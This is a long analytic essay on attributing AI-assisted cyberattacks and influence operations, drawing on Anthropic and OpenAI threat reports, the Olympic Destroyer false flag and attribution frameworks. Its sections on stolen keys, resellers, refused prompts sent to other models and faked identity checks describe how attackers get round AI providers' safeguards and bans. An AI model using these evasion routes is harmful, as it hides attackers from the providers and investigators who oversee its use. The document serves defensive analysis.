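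Security researchers complained about this almost immediately. Kevin Beaumont said that the report had no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders search their own networks for the same attacker, and that existing tools already detected the techniques it described. In the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Toby Murray also pointed out the lack of indicators, which good incident reports usually include. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who found no indicator or "attribution hint". The same article contrasts Anthropic with the security company Volexity, which had published indicators a month earlier in a report on a suspected Chinese group that used AI.

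The critics wanted Anthropic to publish indicators, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, and to support its attribution. Indicators would have helped a company find out whether the group had attacked it, but they would not have shown that China sponsored the group. To support that claim, Anthropic would have had to publish at least an outline of its reasoning, which it could have done without releasing any addresses.

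Klein answered that Anthropic had given indicators to technology companies, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, and did not want to release them to the general public. CyberScoop does not report a fuller explanation. A provider has decent reasons to keep its logs private, since attackers can learn from a published trace what gave them away, and the records contain victims' data. Those reasons are weaker grounds for leaving out the argument for the attribution, some of which Klein gave to a reporter the same week.

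Others doubted that a Chinese state group would have used Claude at all. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that in the attackers' place she would have built something in-house, since an American provider was likely to catch them. She suspected that they had wanted Washington to notice. In 2026 Anthropic reported that a Chinese municipal police unit and a local state security bureau had used Claude for routine surveillance work, and that the bureau had written a manual on it. These cases weaken the first part of her argument, since Chinese officials do seem to use American models for sensitive work, although this evidence also comes from Anthropic. Nobody has produced evidence that the GTG-1002 operators wanted to be caught.

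Some of the criticism was about Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see Claude's abilities, and LeCun worked for a competitor, but neither interest is evidence of whether the attackers were Chinese.

Anthropic also worded the attribution differently in its two publications. In a shorter announcement published with the full report, Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, and Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* quoted "high confidence" the next day. In the full report, Anthropic stated the attribution as fact, so someone who read only that report would not have learned that it was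 a judgement and could be wrong.

The qualification soon disappeared as other people repeated the finding. On 26 November the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called it a "PRC [People's Republic of China] Cyber Operation". For the December hearing, Graham (2025), the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, wrote "CCP [Chinese Communist Party]-sponsored" on his witness form, without a confidence level. In September 2026 Anthropic called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored". That may just be house style, because the company now uses "suspected" for state-sponsored groups in general.

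The committee's press release relied on Anthropic's report, so it does not corroborate the attribution. A commentary in SC Media soon after the report's publication noted that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed it. The attribution to China is plausible, and Anthropic is in a better position to judge than its critics. But outsiders who repeat it should say that they are relying on Anthropic's word.

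Anthropic's September 2026 report lists domains, network addresses, malware names or social media accounts for many cases, so defenders can do much more with it than with the report on GTG-1002. For the dating-app studio, it lists the operator's domains, a proxy address and the names of two app packages. Anthropic shared the details about Apple's and Google's app stores with those companies privately. It also omitted the institutions and countries from the biology cases because the people involved are working scientists whom exposure could harm. The reasoning behind each attribution is still uneven, ranging from a full account of how a group exposed itself to a bare statement that Anthropic had identified someone.

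### The students in Hunan

A provider can identify individual people without knowing who sponsors them, as Anthropic did with GTG-10007. Anthropic describes the group as a team of Chinese speakers, probably living in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province. It identified two of them as undergraduates in a university's school of computer and communication engineering. One had been an intern at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing with another, QiAnXin, for a job in offensive cyber operations. Anthropic withheld their names and did not explain how it learned these details. The students may have told Claude themselves, for example while asking for help with a job application.

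The group targeted about fifty organisations. It took students' personal data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. Its agents also searched for unknown flaws in security products, and one workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

Some of this looks like work for a state. The group surveyed foreign government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia. Its thirteen collection agents gathered military doctrine and defence reporting that matched Chinese intelligence priorities. Another program turned the results into something like intelligence reports and sent them to a portal. Anthropic calls the whole operation espionage.

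Other facts fit a state sponsor less well. The material the agents collected was public. According to Anthropic, when the operators themselves worked inside a network, the victim was always in China, and a foreign intelligence service has little obvious reason to want Chinese companies hacked. The Southeast Asian records are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, unless the agents took them without a person directing each step. Students who want a career in offensive security also have their own reasons to collect exploits, and unknown flaws can be worth money.

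Anthropic did not name a sponsor, and the published evidence does not support naming one. It would help to know who read the reports on the portal, or whether anyone paid the students or sent them a list of targets. A provider might find a sponsor's message in a prompt, but it won't find instructions given by phone or in person.

Press coverage had already lost some detail. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, wrote that two undergraduates ran the search for flaws. Anthropic wrote only that two of the operators were undergraduates, so the others might be classmates or older people with official connections.

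### Stolen keys

An attacker who uses someone else's API key leaves no sign-up or payment details of their own, so the activity at first looks to the provider like the key owner's. Anthropic lists this concealment as one of three benefits of a stolen key, along with free computing and the money from selling the key on the black market.

Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it, stole AI keys during their break-ins and switched to using them for their own work. They used one key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity company and continued an attack on a non-profit organisation. Another criminal, GTG-50020, switched to a victim's keys automatically. That victim held keys from several AI providers, so the records of a single attack could be spread across several companies, all under the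 victim's name.

A provider can still tell the intruder from the owner because they do different work. A company that uses Claude to answer customers' questions does not normally start probing French shops at night. Intruders also continue their existing projects when they switch to a stolen key. While the ShinyHunters affiliates were using the stolen key, frkoo kept developing the same shop selling stolen payment cards, behind the same imitation police domain.

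GTG-50029, the hacktivist who attacked European political parties using stolen keys, is a similar case. Anthropic tracked 42 targets, and the hacktivist got into at least 14 of them. The traffic moved from key to key, but the same custom tools kept appearing, including a search engine for looking up, by name, people linked to a political movement. Anthropic concluded that one person had done all of it but did not publish a name.

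Stolen keys hide the attacker's identity better than they hide the connection between attacks. Investigators can still cluster attacks by the attacker's tools, targets and language, but the billing records lead to the victim whose key was stolen. To name the attacker, they need other evidence, such as the server that sent the requests or the site where the stolen data ended up.

### Resellers and the use of several models

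Resellers cause a different problem, because the account may belong to one party and the prompts to many others. One account that Anthropic investigated had been used to help write a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The account turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. If the investigators had treated the account as one person, they would have attributed all of these customers' requests to that person.

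Some resellers depend on stolen accounts supplied by other resellers. GTG-50021, the Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group behind the fake "Claude" access, also stole its customers' Anthropic logins and sold them to resellers. A later request from one of these logins might therefore come from the original customer or from someone who got access through several resales.

The middleman may be a well-known AI company. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek, like Moonshot, secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude. One request came from an IT worker who was handling data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry and believed DeepSeek was answering. Anthropic could read the prompts and trace the accounts to DeepSeek, but the person who typed the prompts was DeepSeek's customer. Some resellers keep copies of their users' exchanges to sell as training data, so an investigator with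 the legal power to demand those copies might learn more from the reseller than from the provider.

Attackers who use several models leave each provider with only part of the evidence. The platform for life-science researchers sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, so Anthropic's records lacked some of the most revealing ones. In the dating-app case, the prompts looked like ordinary role-play, and nobody could have recognised the fraud from a single exchange. Providers can combine their evidence if they talk to each other. A tip from OpenAI about a customer who kept coming back after a ban led Anthropic to a network of fake political posts in Kenya.

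### Open-weight models

Even when an attacker uses an open-weight model, an outside company may have records of that use, depending on where the model runs. The LAMEHUG malware, for example, accessed its model through Hugging Face, which could have kept such records.

Some attackers use a provider's model alongside one on their own computers. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system uses a model on the service's own computers to write dossiers. Anthropic could identify the likely customer from the design work, but it cannot see whom the service now watches with the system. Banning the consultant did not shut the system down. A Chinese military researcher who built software for suppressing air defences also ran a private model alongside Claude.

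Published cases give a skewed picture because attackers who relied on local models from the start do not appear in any provider's report, and the most careful attackers have good reason to work that way. Investigators have to pursue attackers who use local models as they did before AI services existed, through victims' networks, seized computers, payments and informants.

### Identity checks

Providers can also ask customers to prove who they are. Anthropic can require this when it sees signs of abuse, such as the resale of Claude or use from China, Russia or Iran, where it does not offer its services. It bans accounts that fail. Most users are never asked, which protects their privacy but leaves many accounts without a verified name.

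A determined customer can soon return after a ban. Anthropic removed the life-science platform's accounts in May 2026, but the platform's operator was back within days. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partner services that stored no content.

Criminals can also get around stricter checks. GTG-50020 stockpiled verified accounts on cryptocurrency exchanges and online marketplaces. It also lured people to fake verification pages, where they completed a genuine identity check and the group took over the session. Other kinds of company ran those checks, but an AI provider's checks could fail in the same way. The provider's record would then show a real person with real documents who had nothing to do with the attack.

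Even an honest identity check shows only who opened the account. A reseller can pass it and then let strangers in, and a thief can use a stolen key whose owner may have passed the check years ago. The check still gives investigators somebody to question and makes each new account more expensive for the attacker. For the most sensitive biological work, Anthropic wants to open its strongest models only to users whose institutions it has vetted, and to keep records of what they do.

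## Attributing an intrusion to a group or a state

Most people who investigate an intrusion never see an AI provider's records. They have the victim's logs, the intruder's malware and the addresses of the servers it contacted, and they want to know whether they have seen the same attacker before. Security companies follow a fairly settled procedure for this, and AI has changed the value of the clues much more than it has changed the procedure.

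### From traces to a cluster

An analyst starts by collecting traces, such as files, commands, network addresses and times, and notes what the intruder looked for and took. *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) describes a now-standard way to sort this evidence. It breaks an intrusion into events. In each event, an adversary uses a capability, such as malware, over some infrastructure, such as a rented server, against a victim. These four features are drawn as the corners of a diamond, and the lines between them show how an analyst can use one feature to find another.

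Suppose a shipping company finds an unfamiliar program on a laptop. The program contacts a domain, and registration records show that the same customer registered a second domain that day. A port authority then finds traffic to the second domain in its own logs. The analyst has moved from a capability (the program) to infrastructure (the domains) to a new victim (the port authority), whose machines may hold tools that the shipping company never saw. Caltagirone and colleagues call this pivoting. They expect most features of an event to be unknown when an analyst first records it, and they attach a confidence value to each feature. According to the reference site Trackr.Live, the adversary often stays unknown even when the capability, infrastructure and victim are known.

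The analyst then puts the events against each victim in order and compares the sequences with each other and with known clusters. The analyst must judge how much overlap is enough to link two sequences. Two intruders who rent from the same hosting company, or download the same free tool, may have nothing else in common.

Before naming anyone, the analyst should test rival explanations. One way to do this, described in the *Threat Attribution Framework* from TrendAI, a unit of the security company Trend Micro, is to build the strongest alternative explanation and look for evidence against it. If the evidence doesn't rule it out, the analyst cannot raise the confidence level. In the port authority case, the alternative might be that one seller registered both domains and sold them to different criminals.

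### Scores and names

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published its Attribution Framework in July 2025. Unit 42 uses three levels:

- An activity cluster usually needs at least two related events and a written reason for connecting them. Nobody has to know who is behind it.
- A temporary threat group requires confidence that a single actor is involved. Unit 42 normally watches the activity for at least six months first, so that it does not lump unrelated opportunists together.
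- A named threat actor requires high confidence, several pieces of evidence at each corner of the diamond, and more than one reliable source.

A review board with members from several research teams discusses the findings before each promotion. Analysts must also consider whether the attacker chose the victims to implicate someone else.

Unit 42 grades each piece of evidence from A to F for the reliability of its source and from 1 to 6 for its credibility. Its own telemetry starts at A, and an analyst lowers the grade if the intruder may have interfered with the logging. An IP address starts at 4, "doubtfully true", because one address can host many unrelated services and can change hands quickly. The analyst can improve that score if, for example, the malware has the address written into its code and is contacting it during a live incident.

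TrendAI uses similar scales but does not let analysts adjust the scores during a case. A single IP address is always D4, a custom malware loader (a program that installs other malware) A2, and consistent targeting of one sector B2. Fixed scores stop analysts from overrating evidence they favour, but Unit 42's approach makes better use of context. Neither company gives an error rate for its scheme, and one would be hard to measure because the true attacker is rarely confirmed. A good source grade can also mislead, because it means that the analyst trusts the record, and even a perfectly reliable log can contain a clue that the attacker planted.

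Companies often use different labels for what looks like the same group, such as APT28, Fancy Bear and Sofacy. This is partly house style. Unit 42 names groups after constellations, and TrendAI combines an element that stands for the motive with a mythical creature. But Data Centre Solutions' *Understanding threat attribution in cybersecurity* gives better reasons: companies have different data, cluster it differently and reach different levels of confidence. Two labels may therefore cover sets of incidents that only partly overlap, so a table that treats them as synonyms can mislead.

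Labels also change as evidence arrives. Unit 42 described a malicious program called Bookworm in 2015, connected that activity to the group Stately Taurus in 2023, and completed the link between the group and the malware in 2025.

### The Olympic Destroyer false flag

In February 2018 malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The Games' website went down, so people could not print their tickets, and the Wi-Fi failed for reporters. Researchers soon found clues in the malware, which they called Olympic Destroyer, that led to hackers from three countries. Talos, the security research team of Cisco, went through them:

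- North Korea: the malware looked for a file called evtchk.txt, and a branch of the North Korean group Lazarus had used a file called evtchk.bat in a bank theft. Both attackers' malware also wiped only the first 4,096 bytes of large files.
- China: the security company Intezer found that 18.5% of the code matched a tool of the Chinese group APT3. A function for generating encryption keys matched one that, according to Intezer, only the Chinese group APT10 had used.
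- Russia: the malware spread through networks and handled stolen passwords much as NotPetya had.

Comparing code was a reasonable method, and Recorded Future credits it with helping to tie the WannaCry attack to Lazarus. But anyone could have imitated Lazarus's file names and wiping routine from published descriptions. APT3 had built its tool on Mimikatz, a free program for stealing passwords, and the Olympic attackers could have taken the same code directly from Mimikatz. Talos found the evidence contradictory and did not name a culprit.

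The best clue pointing to North Korea was the "Rich header", a record that Microsoft's development software puts into most Windows programs, listing the tools that built them. The header in the Olympic wiper was identical to one in a Lazarus program. On its research site, Securelist, the security company Kaspersky explains how its analysts found that somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program. The header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, from 1998, but the rest of the file referred to a Windows component that did not exist then and contained start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces.

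The analysts found another version of the wiper, which someone had uploaded from France to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack. If its timestamp is right, the attackers built it less than two hours after they hit the Pyeongchang hotels. They had removed a 60-minute delay, and this time the header was genuine. Kaspersky thinks they were in a hurry and forgot to fake it. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) reports that Kaspersky also noticed a mismatch in the passwords protecting the malware, since Lazarus used more than 30 characters and the Olympic attackers used "123".

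This largely cleared Lazarus but did not identify the attacker. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* called the attribution an open question. The attackers had used a VPN provider and a hosting company that Sofacy had also used, but both sell to anyone.

The analyst Michael Matonis got further by tracing the attackers' infrastructure. He found that they had used it against Ukrainian targets nearly a year before the Games, according to *Meet GRU Unit 74455* (2019), a repost of an article by Andy Greenberg in *Wired*. Russia had an obvious reason to attack those targets, unlike China and North Korea. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) reports that in October 2020 a US grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, on charges that included the Olympic attack. An indictment is only an accusation, but this one is consistent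 with Matonis's findings.

The forgery failed because a header has to match many other details of the program. A language model could help today's attackers find mismatches before releasing the malware, or rebuild the program with the old tools so that the header is genuine, but it could not change which organisations they had attacked the year before.

### Which clues keep their value

Skill used to be a common way to narrow the suspects. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) give some figures on skill in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, drawn from Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts. They matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE's catalogue of attack methods and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combined the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm.

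The median account used AI for 16 techniques, which Guru and colleagues say might have suggested a well-resourced operation five years ago. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28), as did the number of techniques with risk (r = 0.27), so each accounts for less than 8% of the variation in risk. GTG-1002, the espionage group that Anthropic attributed to China, had the maximum score of 100 and used 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more.

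These figures concern risk, and Guru and colleagues did not test whether skill can distinguish a government's hackers from criminals. They also chose accounts they had enough detail about, and counted only what people used the model for. The range of attackers that Anthropic caught running similar campaigns is better evidence on attribution. Skill may still narrow the list of suspects when an attack needs something a model cannot supply, such as an insider or a visit to the building.

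The use of AI in an intrusion does not narrow the list of suspects. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that every threat actor now presumably uses AI in some way.

Fluent language has also lost much of its value as evidence of an attacker's origin. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes an attacker whose open-source platform could write fake login pages in Japanese. A few years ago, good Japanese would have suggested that someone on the team spoke it. Notes that operators write for themselves are a somewhat better clue, but an attacker can ask a model for comments in any language.

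Coding style has also become weaker evidence. TrendAI gives a custom loader a high score, A2, because such tools take effort to develop and often persist across campaigns. An AI model reduces that effort and makes the tool easy to replace, so the score now looks too high unless other evidence supports the match. Some patterns also come from the AI platform rather than the attacker. The attacker in the Japan case had files on at least 19 organisations, each with a report in the same format, but the platform produced that format, and anyone else using it would leave similar reports. TrendAI found this attacker's server and those of two other AI-assisted operations against Japan, and it reported no evidence that the three shared an operator.

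Infrastructure remains more reliable evidence, because an attacker still has to get servers and domains from somewhere, and reusing them links the attacks. But AI may make some finer clues less reliable. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 had AI agents research and register domains and set up the servers for its phishing emails, so a pattern in the registrations may come from the model rather than the group.

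The choice of victims is still one of the best clues to a motive, since an attacker who wants drone designs has to break into an organization that has them. It is less useful when a tool attacks any unpatched system it finds. In that case, what the intruder searches for and copies after getting in is a better clue than the list of victims.

Working hours still have some value as evidence once the analyst excludes what agents did on a schedule, and operators' mistakes are still often the best evidence. TrendAI could study the three operations in Japan because their operators had left exposed servers that held target lists, logs and command histories.

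### Three cases from 2026

Google's exploit_agent case shows how little a language clue can establish about who is behind an attack. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that compares widely used software before and after a security update, infers which flaw the update fixed, writes an exploit and launches it. Google believes nobody directed any stage of the intrusion. Data on the attackers' server showed that they had targeted French media, entertainment and education websites.

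Google attributed the operation to Russian speakers because of Russian comments in the code. One comment, in a configuration file, was an instruction to enter API keys there and not in a chat. That sounds like a chatbot's advice, and chatbots usually answer in the language of the question, so perhaps someone had asked for help in Russian. But millions of people outside Russia speak Russian, and a forger could easily have added the comments. Another script deleted webshells, the backdoors that rival attackers had left on web servers. This might suggest criminals who wanted the servers to themselves, but the evidence is weak. Google did not name a group or state, and the published evidence would not have supported doing so.

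Anthropic described its attribution of GTG-20006 as "consistent with public reporting" that linked the actor to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that the US and British governments say is part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic also reported that one operator spoke Russian and used the handle "JackPoterz".

The targets are more persuasive evidence. The group scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations, copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, and spent several days reverse-engineering the software of a drone's vision system. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used their systems to reach guests, with a particular interest in people connected with Ukraine. Few criminals would have much use for all this, and Russia is the obvious government to want it.

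Russia has several intelligence services, and the targets do not show which one was responsible. Anthropic relied on other people's reports to link the activity to Midnight Blizzard, but did not say which reports made that link or state a confidence level. The same facts might also be "consistent" with other Russian groups. Agreement with earlier reports is also weaker evidence if the investigators used those reports to find the accounts, because some of the evidence is then counted twice. Anthropic may have better evidence in its telemetry. Based on what it has published, the conclusion that this was Russian state espionage is well supported, and the attribution to Midnight Blizzard is plausible.

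GREYVIBE is the best documented of the three cases. WithSecure, a Finnish security company, gave this name to a group that had attacked Ukrainian targets since at least August 2025. The group sent phishing emails and ran fake adult-club websites, whose victims included Ukrainian soldiers. WithSecure found indicators that the group used ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Ideogram. The group probably wrote LegionRelay, one of its main programs, with a model's help. Design flaws in that program let WithSecure watch some of the group's activity over an extended period.

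WithSecure could therefore compare many clues. The code contained Russian comments, the control panels were in Russian, and the operators communicated in Russian and translated between Russian and Ukrainian. Their machines had Russian settings and ran on Moscow time, UTC+3. Over several months, the operators' activity on victims' computers fitted a Moscow working day. Istanbul shares that time zone and Kyiv uses it in summer, so the hours alone would be weak evidence. However, a forger would have had to keep up all these details for months in places that outsiders were not supposed to see.

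The group's motives and connections were less clear. WithSecure had high confidence that the activity served Russian state interests. It also found signs of ordinary crime, such as cryptocurrency-mining software on a few victims' machines and early files with names like "totallyunsus". WithSecure had moderate confidence that the group had ties to cybercriminals, and low-to-moderate confidence that current or former criminals belonged to it. It did not decide whether these criminals had been absorbed into a state group, worked independently on state orders, or formed a mixed team with state operators.

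WithSecure first thought that only GREYVIBE used the program PhantomRelay, but later found a basic version in criminal activity that seemed unrelated. An analyst who had scored the program as unique to GREYVIBE would have blamed the group for other people's attacks. WithSecure expects AI to make attribution based on shared tools less reliable, because a group can keep rewriting or replacing its tools.

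### Letting a model do the attribution

Researchers have tried to automate parts of this work, with mixed results. In an early test, Rosenberg, Sicard and David (2017), in *DeepAPT*, trained a neural network on records of what malware did when it ran. The network identified the country of origin of 1,000 test files with 94.6% accuracy, but it only had to choose between Russia and China. The correct answers came from analysts' earlier attributions, so the figure measures how often the network agreed with those analysts, including on any files they had misattributed.

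Language models can also read the written reports. For *CTIBench* (2024), Alam, Bhusal and colleagues took 50 public reports on attacks, removed the name of the group responsible and asked several models to supply it. GPT-4 named the right group in 52% of cases, and either the right group or a related one in 86%. The difference matters because a related group may work for another agency, and a government that imposes sanctions has to name the right one.

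Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 and would probably do better, but a higher score on this test would be hard to interpret. The reports are public, so a model may have memorized who the attacker was. Each report also contains evidence that an analyst has already selected and explained, often with a particular culprit in mind. In a real investigation, the model would have to start from raw logs.

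Guru, Moss and Kochenderfer (2025) tried part of that task in *On Technique Identification and Threat-Actor Attribution using LLMs and Embedding Models*. They had GPT-4 extract attackers' techniques from written reports, but its lists did not match MITRE's human-made lists well. A classifier trained on GPT-4's lists still did better than the baseline at identifying the group, so the lists contained some useful information.

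For now, a model is more useful for searching old cases and proposing rival explanations than for deciding who was responsible. A fairer test of attribution would use raw evidence from incidents that happened after the model was trained, include attackers it had never seen, and let it answer that it didn't know. Some cases should contain planted clues, like those in Olympic Destroyer that pointed to North Korea, to test whether they mislead the model.

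## Attributing an influence operation to its organisers and sponsors

Unlike an intruder, who tries to go unnoticed, an influence operation has to put its work in front of the public, so investigators have plenty of posts, articles and videos to study. Attribution is difficult because people with no connection to the operation often publish much the same things.

### Three kinds of evidence

Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, sort the evidence into three kinds:

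- Technical evidence is the digital trail, such as network addresses, the ownership of web domains and financial ties.
- Behavioural evidence is how the operators work, including when accounts post, which accounts share each other's material and how they disguise themselves.
- Contextual evidence is the content itself and its political setting, including who would gain from it.

The evidence for an attribution can come from open sources, a company's private records or secret intelligence. Pamment and Smith treat the decision to accuse somebody publicly as a separate legal and ethical judgement.

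Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 published reports on influence operations. In 95% of them, researchers had analysed the narratives or the political background, which anyone can do by reading the posts. Only 15% included a check of who owned a website's domain. Researchers made their own attribution in 19 reports and cited somebody else's in 26, usually one that relied on data Facebook or Twitter had not released. Pamment and Smith call such attributions "inherited", and five reports that inherit one platform's conclusion amount to only one finding.

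### Why similar opinions prove little

Contextual evidence is the easiest to collect and to misread. In 2018 Facebook removed a group that a hostile actor had set up to promote a demonstration. Hundreds of real people had already sincerely signed up, and an analyst who treated them as conspirators would have wrongly accused them all. Asking who benefits can also mislead, since operators can design their material to look like someone else's.

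To show coordination, an investigator needs to find something that people acting independently would be unlikely to produce. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a story that appears on an aggregator site before its supposed source has published it. Identical wording is weaker evidence than it looks, because newspapers reprint news agency stories and campaigners give supporters text to paste.

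An AI provider can sometimes see the coordination directly. OpenAI investigated accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network. UNITED24 Media reports that in one instance a single prompt produced seven draft posts, six of which then appeared on different X accounts. To readers on X, the posts looked like the views of six people who agreed, but OpenAI could see that they came from the same request. That is hard to explain unless somebody was supplying posts to all six accounts.

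### An organiser without a known client

Shared hosting was one link between the fake news sites that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, the French advertising agency. That link would have been weak on its own, because many websites can share a network address. Smith and colleagues examined a Russian disinformation site whose address also served about 1,700 other websites. They also describe a better test, which analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue used to find sites that the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik had set up to get around an EU ban. The analysts counted a site only if it shared at least two technical traces with known RT or Sputnik sites, such as a network address and a Google Analytics tracking code. The tracking code is stronger evidence than the address because it is meant to send a site's visitor figures to whoever manages the site.

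In LKM's case, Anthropic's own records and the hosting evidence were enough to identify the organiser but not the client. The clue about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo fits several governments, companies and political groups. Further study of the articles would probably not settle who paid, but an invoice might. Smith and colleagues consider financial records among the strongest evidence, but outside researchers can rarely get them. In this case, people who can demand the agency's accounts are best placed to find the client.

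Commercial organisers appear repeatedly in reports of influence operations. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a campaign from Russia that looked like the work of a marketing company. Such a company may have both government and private clients, so even a proven government contract would not show that the government paid for a particular campaign.

### What it takes to name a state

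Public accusations often blur the difference between a country and its government. Smith and colleagues distinguish four degrees of precision. An investigator may know only that the operators were based in a country, or that they had ties to an organisation there. A stronger finding connects the organisation to the government, for instance through a contract. The most complete finding identifies the individuals, their employer and the authority they worked under.

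They also adapt Healey's scale of state responsibility to influence operations and suggest what evidence each step needs. If officials merely repeat an operation's stories, the state may have encouraged it. Informal contact between officials and operators suggests that the state shaped it. An investigator would look for contracts, shared information or technical help to show that the state coordinated the operation, and for proof of command to show that the state ordered it. Evidence for the upper steps is seldom public. Smith and colleagues placed one Russian campaign about corruption in Ukraine between "state-shaped" and "state-coordinated", with high confidence. A range like this is more informative than "Kremlin-backed", which could mean any of these steps.

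Anthropic went further up this scale in a case it labels GTG-04001, which concerns Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the Central African Republic. An outside tip and Anthropic's own records together pointed to an operation directed by the Russian state. The two are stronger evidence together than either is alone, provided that the source of the tip learned of the operation independently. A tip can connect an account to an institution that never appears in its prompts, and the records can show whether the account's work is consistent with that connection. The station's output alone could not show that the Russian state directed the operation, because a station may broadcast pro-Russian material out of conviction or for advertising money.

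### Dark Clark

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian operation in Latin America that the company calls Dark Clark. The operators wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Russian and used VPNs, because OpenAI does not offer its service in Russia. They used an invented woman named Mia Clark to run the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They spent much of their effort trying to damage Ukraine's reputation.

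The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior whom OpenAI could not identify. These reports discussed wage scales and whom to hire and fire (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). OpenAI inferred from this that the Russians probably controlled the centre, rather than working for it or watching it. This is a good inference, since outsiders do not normally set an organisation's wages.

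The center's local employees apparently did not know any of this. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), they did their research in good faith and produced much of what the center published. Ordinary attribution methods would have led investigators to these employees, who had real names and wrote genuine articles, and naming them as Russian agents would have been a serious mistake.

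The operators' reports are much better evidence of who ran the center than of what it achieved. People exaggerate when they report to their superiors, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that these operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. In one report, they claimed to have posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles detest. OpenAI found some support for this claim in matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press.

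OpenAI did not name a Russian agency. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology, a reported successor to Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence network, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. This would be consistent with the operators working for Politology, competing with it or hoping to be hired by it.

Other writers went further. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, raised a possible connection to that network and added that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, reportedly now controls it. The Russian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty attributed the operation outright to Russia's "special services" in its introduction to Dubrovsky's article on the case. An analyst who links the ChatGPT accounts to the SVR this way has to accept that the operators belonged to Politology, that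 Politology inherited Prigozhin's network, and that the SVR runs it. If each claim were 80% likely given the ones before it, there would be only about a 51% chance that all three were true.

### Before and after publication

AI providers and social media platforms see different parts of an operation. The provider sees drafts, instructions and sometimes the operators' paperwork. The platform sees which accounts post the result, their creation dates, their email and network addresses, and who responds. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2024) lists several of these records among the technical evidence that platforms hold.

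The International Burke Institute claimed to be an "expert community" in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains that the company's investigation began with ChatGPT accounts, very likely in Russia, whose users were generating posts to promote the institute. The users told ChatGPT to remove any sign that a Russian had written the posts. An honest writer may ask a model to fix their English, but has less reason to ask it to hide their nationality.

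The rest of the evidence came from the public website, which ChatGPT had not written. OpenAI checked 36 articles there and found that 34 were copies, some under the wrong author's name. One article about Germany mentioned "the Svetofor coalition", which Germans call the traffic-light coalition. *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, but the word exists in other Slavic languages too, so the slip suggests machine translation from a Slavic language but does not establish which one.

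Others could test parts of this. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt found that the institute listed at least three current or former experts from her own organisation, the Council on Foreign Relations, and that none of them had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being a partner. After reviewing information from OpenAI, Meta disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. It reported that the operators had also tried to plant invented papers by invented authors on academic websites. The institute disputed the press coverage in an unsigned statement but, according to Brandt, did not address UNICEF's denial.

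These checks show that the institute was a sham, but not that Russians ran it. For that, outsiders depend mostly on OpenAI's account records. OpenAI also found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, but said it could not determine their relationship to the operators. They might be partners, paid helpers or dupes, like the researchers in Latin America.

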